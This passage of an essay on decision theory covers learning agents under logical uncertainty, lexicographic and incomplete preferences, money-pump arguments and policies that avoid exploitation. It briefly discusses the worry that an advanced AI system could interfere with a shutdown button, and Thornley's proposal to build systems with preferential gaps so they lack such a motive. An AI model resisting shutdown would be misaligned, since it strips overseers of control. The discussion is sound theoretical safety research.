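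Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to some distant binary digit of pi. Standard decision theory requires it to work out the digit, but this would take far too long. One hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and promises 0.6. Because this promise is always met, the agent can't go on estimating less than 0.6. By the first condition, the agent must then earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, betting on them earns only 0.5 on average, so it has to take the certain reward almost every time.

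The theory also covers choices in which the agent's own behaviour affects what its options are worth. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew everything about itself would face a contradiction, because it would always prefer the option it wasn't going to choose. But the second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so by the same argument as before, the agent learns to choose the first.

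Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by having the hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money to bid. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance that adds up without limit over time, so one that has run out can always bid again later. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which prevents the agent from overestimating its rewards in the long run.

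They prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option guaranteed to pay at least a certain amount, its average reward will be at least that high in the long run. It also learns to value random gambles at their expected reward, so it behaves like an expected utility maximizer when that is feasible. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in a case like that of the twins, although each aims only at its own immediate reward. But the theory doesn't guarantee cooperation, since the agents can also learn to act nastily nearly all the time.

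These results don't solve the problem of the button. The agent tries to maximize the reward from its current decision and ignores the effects on later ones, but the harm of never pressing the button doesn't appear on any single day. The agent also has to observe its rewards. The woman who plants an orchard for her great-grandchildren will never see whether the trees bear fruit, so she can't test hypotheses about how much good the orchard will do.

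Logical induction can put a price on the orchard even if the shares never pay out. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether they could strengthen their two conditions to give their agents coherent estimates like a logical inductor's. They also conjecture that one could build an agent that meets their conditions from a logical inductor that sometimes acts randomly or in a way that is too hard to predict.

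## Rational choice with no numerical representation

Jeffrey and Demski don't start from a function on worlds, but both still assign a number to every proposition. Other critics make the stronger claim that an agent can be rational even if no real-valued function represents her preferences. Most of them reject completeness, but an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive can also lack a utility function.

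### Lexicographic preferences

Suppose a patient compares treatments by her chance of survival, x, and their comfort, y, each on a scale from 0 to 1. She always prefers a better chance of survival, and considers comfort only when the chances are exactly equal. Such preferences are called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

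These preferences rank every pair of points in the unit square, and they are transitive. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out that no utility function represents them. Suppose there were such a function u. For each x, the patient prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so there is a rational number q(x) strictly between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). If x is less than x′, she prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1), so

q(x) < u(x, 1) < u(x′, 0) < q(x′).

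Every x therefore has its own rational number. But there are uncountably many values of x and only countably many rational numbers, so u can't exist.

The patient's ranking is not continuous. She ranks treatments with no comfort and survival chances of 0.6, 0.51, 0.501 and so on above (0.5, 1), but these treatments approach (0.5, 0), which she ranks below (0.5, 1).

The proof also requires uncountably many treatments. If doctors state survival and comfort in whole percentages, s and c, the function 101·s + c represents her ranking, because one extra point of survival adds more to it than 100 points of comfort. Every complete and transitive ranking of countably many options has a utility function.

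But this function is only ordinal, and expected utility theory needs a cardinal one. Suppose someone ranks lotteries over death, getting nothing and getting ten dollars by minimizing the chance of death, and then by maximizing the chance of ten dollars. She satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity. If death has a utility of 0 and getting nothing has a utility of 1, ten dollars must have a utility of 1 + d for some positive d. She would refuse any chance of death to get the money, but an expected utility maximizer would accept some small chance, ε, because (1 − ε)(1 + d) is greater than 1 when ε is small enough.

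Two numbers describe her preferences, one for survival and one for money. More generally, Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that if there are finitely many prizes and an agent's preferences satisfy the other three axioms, we can represent those preferences with lists of expected utilities, compared like words in a dictionary.

Lexicographic preferences are consistent but hard to follow in practice. The patient would accept a year of pain to raise her chance of survival by one in a billion. Two real treatments almost never offer exactly the same chance of survival, so comfort would hardly ever affect her choice.

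### Preferences with gaps

A more common reason for doubting that preferences have a numerical representation is that people can't always rank their options. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. She prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but she may still not prefer it to the album.

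A is the egg, A+ is the egg with a dollar, and B is the album. She prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B. She can't be indifferent in both cases, because then A+ and A would each be exactly as good as B, and so as good as each other. Thornley says she has a "preferential gap" between the egg and the album.

Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills, by contrast, is indifferent. If we add a bill to one pot, she will prefer that pot, and if we remove a bill from it, she will prefer the other. Any improvement to one option, however small, ends indifference, whereas a gap can remain after some improvements.

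The fact that an agent has to choose something doesn't show that her preferences are complete. She might choose the album arbitrarily, and this doesn't make it exactly as good as the egg.

The argument from small improvements assumes transitivity. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that we could equally well assume completeness and conclude that transitivity fails, because the agent is indifferent between A+ and B, and between B and A, but still prefers A+ to A. The example therefore refutes completeness only for someone who already has a reason to trust transitivity more than completeness. This seems logically right, though many people find it easier to believe that the egg and the album are hard to compare than that they are exactly equal.

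A person whose preferences have gaps can still choose rationally. Offered all three options, she can take A+ or B, since she wouldn't rather have anything else. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) suggest that arguments of this kind may threaten rational choice only if the underlying preferences are complete.

Her preferences may instead be indeterminate rather than incomplete. In that case, she prefers the egg, prefers the album or is indifferent, but there is no fact about which, just as there may be no fact about the exact height at which a person becomes tall. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, considers these two readings of a choice between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer, and argues that the difference between them is crucial to the money-pump argument for transitivity.

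Gustafsson also answers the complaint that completeness demands too many opinions. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he suggests that a preference is a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one compared them. An agent can have such dispositions without having compared every pair of options, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. This reply covers options that nobody has thought about, but not the egg and the album, which the agent has already compared without reaching a ranking.

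### Sets of utility functions

Although no single utility function represents preferences with gaps, a set of them can. The agent prefers one option to another if every function in the set ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. If the functions disagree, she has a gap. With two functions, the egg and the album might look like this:

| Option | First function | Second function | Average |
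|---|---|---|---|
| Album (B) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Egg (A) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Egg and a dollar (A+) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, but they disagree about the album.

Robert Aumann studied preferences of this kind in 1962. He showed that under certain conditions, a single function can still give a higher expected utility to whatever the agent prefers. The average in the table does this, but it also ranks the album above A+, although she doesn't prefer the album. So we can't infer her preferences from the function's rankings alone.

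In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of functions can represent such preferences exactly. They kept transitivity and independence and dropped completeness. They also needed a different continuity axiom. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's, whenever one option lies between two others, some lottery over those two must be exactly as good as it, but there may be no such lottery when preferences have gaps. Under theirs, if each lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the limit of the first sequence must be at least as good as the limit of the second.

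Richard Bradley extended this approach to propositions. According to Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Bradley's theorem represents a broad class of agents with incomplete preferences by sets of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a desirability function. The pairs in a set can rank propositions differently, and the agent's preferences have gaps where they do. In Bolker's uniqueness theorem, by contrast, all the pairs give the same complete ranking.

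Suppose the woman who values a dry picnic at 10 and a wet one at −6 can't narrow the probability of rain down further than between 25 and 50 per cent. The picnic's expected value is 6 if the probability is 25 per cent and 2 if it is 50 per cent. If going to the cinema is worth 4, she has a gap between the cinema and the picnic, even though she knows exactly how much she values each kind of picnic. This gap comes from her beliefs, whereas the gap between the egg and the album comes from what she values.

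The philosopher Isaac Levi, who denied that agents should assign probabilities to their own options, also developed a theory of choice between conflicting values. As London and Mohseni describe it, an agent may fail to reconcile her values because she lacks the time, or because there is no correct rate of exchange between them. They add that some moral theories forbid such an exchange. Kantians, for example, hold that treating a person as having a price violates her dignity.

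In Levi's theory, the agent considers every weighted average of her values, and an act is admissible if it ranks highest on at least one such average. If several acts are admissible, she uses further values to choose among them.

Suppose someone wants a flat that is quiet and close to work. One flat scores 1 for quiet and 0 for location, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. If quiet has weight w and location has weight 1 − w, the three are worth w, 1 − w and 0.4. One of the first two is always worth at least 0.5, so the third is inadmissible when all three are available. But if only the first and third are available, the third is best whenever w is less than 0.4, so both are admissible. Both are also admissible if only the second and third are available.

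No utility function yields these choices, because if the third flat tied with each of the others, it would be as good as either of them when all three were available. London and Mohseni point out that Levi's "value structures" are weaker than utility functions for this reason. Levi takes reflection to mean finding the right weights for fixed values, but London and Mohseni think it can change the values themselves.

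Representing an agent by a set of expected utilities has the odd consequence that she may have to prefer a gamble to staying as she is, even though she prefers neither of its results. Suppose a scientist values her research and her family, with no rate of exchange between them. One job would add 3 to the utility of her research and take 1 from that of her family, and another would do the reverse. She neither prefers staying where she is to either job, nor prefers either job to staying, nor is indifferent. But a fair coin toss between the two jobs would add 1 to each value on average, so she must prefer the toss to staying.

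In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), Christian Tarsney, Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears use a similar conflict to argue against gaps in value. Suppose there are two kinds of life, neither better than the other nor exactly as good, and a coin toss decides which kind each of two people gets. In one lottery they get different kinds, and in the other they get the same kind. If we slightly improve one of the first person's possible lives in the first lottery, that lottery gives the first person better prospects than the second lottery does, and gives the second person the same prospects. It therefore seems better overall. But none of its possible outcomes is better than any outcome of the second lottery. Someone who accepts gaps must deny either that better prospects for individuals make a lottery better, or that a better lottery must have some better outcome. The second denial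 seems easier to accept, since a lottery can balance two values in a way that none of its outcomes does.

### The money pump

The usual argument that gaps are irrational is a money pump, which Thornley traces to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent starts with A+, the egg and the dollar. She trades it for the album, and then trades the album for the egg alone. She didn't disprefer what she received in either trade, but she has lost a dollar. Gustafsson's careful version of the argument has roughly these premises:

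1. She prefers A+ to A, but has gaps between A+ and B and between B and A.
2. If she prefers neither of two options, she may choose either.
3. Her choice at each point should depend only on the options still open to her, and not on what she has turned down.
4. It is irrational to end up with A, knowing all the trades in advance, when she could have kept A+ for free.
5. If a sequence of choices is irrational, then at least one of the choices is irrational, unless her preferences or beliefs already were.

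Premises 2 and 3 seem to permit both trades, but premise 4 forbids making them both. Premise 5 then implies that her preferences are at fault.

Unlike someone with cyclic preferences, this agent can easily escape by refusing the second trade and keeping the album. The person trying to exploit her would then have swapped an album for an egg and a dollar, which may not be what he wanted. Gustafsson admits that this makes the pump implausible as a way of exploiting anyone. He also thinks that she can avoid the loss by refusing the first trade, since it might leave her worse off and can't lead to anything she prefers.

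He turns this precaution against her with another pump. She owns the egg and faces up to four choices, all of which she knows in advance:

1. Pay one dollar and leave with the egg, or continue.
2. Pay two dollars and leave with the egg, or continue.
3. Swap the egg for the album and leave, or continue.
4. Keep the egg, or pay a dollar to swap it for the album.

Suppose her gaps are wide enough that a dollar or two doesn't close them. At the fourth choice, she might choose either option. At the third, she should therefore take the album, because continuing could cost her a dollar for the same album and can't give her anything she prefers to it. At the second choice, she is in effect choosing between the album and the egg less two dollars. She has a gap between them, so she might pay. At the first choice, continuing could therefore cost her two dollars and can't lead to anything she prefers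 to the egg less one dollar, so she should pay one dollar. But she could have kept the egg without paying by refusing every offer.

This pump forces the agent to pay, but only if rationality requires precaution. It seems strange for her to pay a dollar to avoid a mistake she could decide not to make. Gustafsson replies that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. He acknowledges, though, that his argument fails if rationality requires her to follow a tie-breaking rule, because such a rule conflicts with premise 3.

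### A policy that avoids the loss

Thornley proposes a rule that an agent never chooses an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. After trading A+ for the album, she keeps the album when someone offers her A. In Gustafsson's second pump, she can continue past the first three choices and keep the egg at the fourth, because she has already turned down the album for free and so won't pay for it.

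Thornley argues that the policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee her later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy would conflict with her preferences if she preferred Y to Z but the policy ruled out Y for being worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. She would have foreseen that turning down X could lead only to something worse, so she wouldn't have turned it down.

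Gustafsson would object that X is no longer available, so the fact that she once turned it down is a sunk cost. That is a good objection to people who act against their present preferences because of what they have already spent. But Thornley's policy settles a choice that her preferences leave open, and following it doesn't make her worse off. An agent who follows it has a good reply to anyone who says that gaps will lead her to lose money. It is less clear whether she can reply to Gustafsson, who asks what would be irrational about making the second trade, since the policy only gives her a way to avoid making it.

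The two also defend different conclusions. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete preferences. Thornley argues against a common prediction in writing on AI safety, that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility because they would otherwise choose strategies that are worse by their own lights. Writers often cite "coherence theorems" in support, but he argues that no such theorems exist. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker aren't about exploitation, and Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

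Some simpler policies fail. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley considers an agent with several utility functions that refuses any trade that one of them ranks as a loss. This agent never gives up A+ for the album, so it avoids the original pump. But suppose it starts with A, and can trade A for the album and then the album for A+. One function ranks the album below A, so the agent refuses the first trade and keeps A. To get A+, it would have to look ahead to the second trade.

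An agent who follows Petersen's rule looks ahead by choosing between whole plans. At each point, she considers the plans that are acceptable by her present preferences and picks one that wasn't worse than any other such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The results cover both agents who reconsider at every step and agents who predict their own later choices, and they extend to many problems that involve chance.

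They don't even require transitivity, only that the agent's comparisons never form a circle in which each option is at least as good as the one before and at least one is strictly better. An older paper, *On money pumps*, goes further and shows that behaviour can violate every standard consistency assumption and still be invulnerable to exploitation. Avoiding loss therefore doesn't by itself require preferences that fit a utility function.

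### Behaving as if preferences were complete

An agent who avoids losses might still end up acting as though she had a utility function. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents* that agents with gaps in their preferences tend to make commitments that fill those gaps.

The scientist's case shows how this could happen. Suppose she will get one of the two job offers, each with probability one half. If she waits and then refuses any job that is worse for either her research or her family, she will stay where she is. If she commits to accepting whichever offer comes, she gains 1 on each value on average, so she has a reason to commit. But someone who maximized a weighted average of the two values, with a weight between 1/4 and 3/4 on research, would also accept either offer.

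More generally, suppose an agent has finitely many utility functions and finitely many plans, and can toss coins to choose between plans. Then any plan that no other plan or coin toss improves on maximizes some weighted average of her functions. The third flat, with its two scores of 0.4, isn't an exception, because a coin toss between the other two flats improves on it, averaging 0.5 on both.

Petersen replies that what an agent chooses is different from what her preferences permit. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay and a bucket of water that lie in different directions. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will get there. But it could have gone to the water without acting against any preference, so its choice doesn't show that it preferred the hay all along.

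One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's rule just completes the agent's preferences at the beginning. The dispute matters to Petersen because Thornley has proposed using gaps in preferences to build AI systems that let people shut them down. A system with no preference between running and being shut down might have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button, but it might have one if its choice of plan settled how to weigh the two.

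The commenter seems right about an agent who can foresee her whole life and choose a plan for all of it. From then on, a utility function fits everything she does. But her preferences didn't determine which function, and she could have chosen a plan that fits a different one.

Most agents can't foresee all their options, and Petersen has separate results for agents who face choices they had never considered. If these choices involve only options from the original problem, following the rule doesn't complete the agent's preferences at all. If new options appear, the number of options she can't compare with one another limits how far her preferences can be completed. Some gaps always remain, however many choices she faces.

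### Whether a constructed function explains anything

Another objection is that a utility function may not tell us much about how an agent works, even if we can always construct one. The woman with cyclic preferences pays a dollar to end up with what she had at the start. If we treat the entire history of her trades as the outcome, we can assign a utility of 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to every other, and she then maximizes utility. But we had to watch her make the trades before we could write down the function, so it couldn't have helped us predict them.

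A utility function is informative to the extent that we can work it out from a few choices and then correctly predict many others. The traveller's is informative, since we worked out her utility for Bangkok from one lottery and could then predict her choice between two other gambles. For a utility function to be informative, there must be limits on how finely we can describe outcomes, because if we could add whatever details we liked, no behaviour would ever conflict with expected utility theory. The reply to Allais that appeals to regret is plausible because many people do feel regret.

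An agent who follows Thornley's policy shows what a constructed function can miss. On one occasion she trades the egg and the dollar for the album, then refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. A function that ranks the album highest fits both choices. On another occasion she declines the first trade, and we need a different function, one that ranks the egg and the dollar together highest. Describing her as having gaps in her preferences and a memory of what she has turned down covers both occasions. It also lets us predict that she will never end up with the egg alone.

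This is a strong objection to using a constructed function to describe what goes on inside an agent. It is weaker against someone who, like Schwarz, uses expected utility only as a standard for which acts are rational. A realist about utility can also accept the objection, because she thinks strengths of desire exist whether or not anyone constructs a function from choices.

The patient who puts survival before comfort is the opposite case. No real-valued function represents her preferences over all possible treatments, but anyone who knows her rule can predict every choice she makes between treatments.
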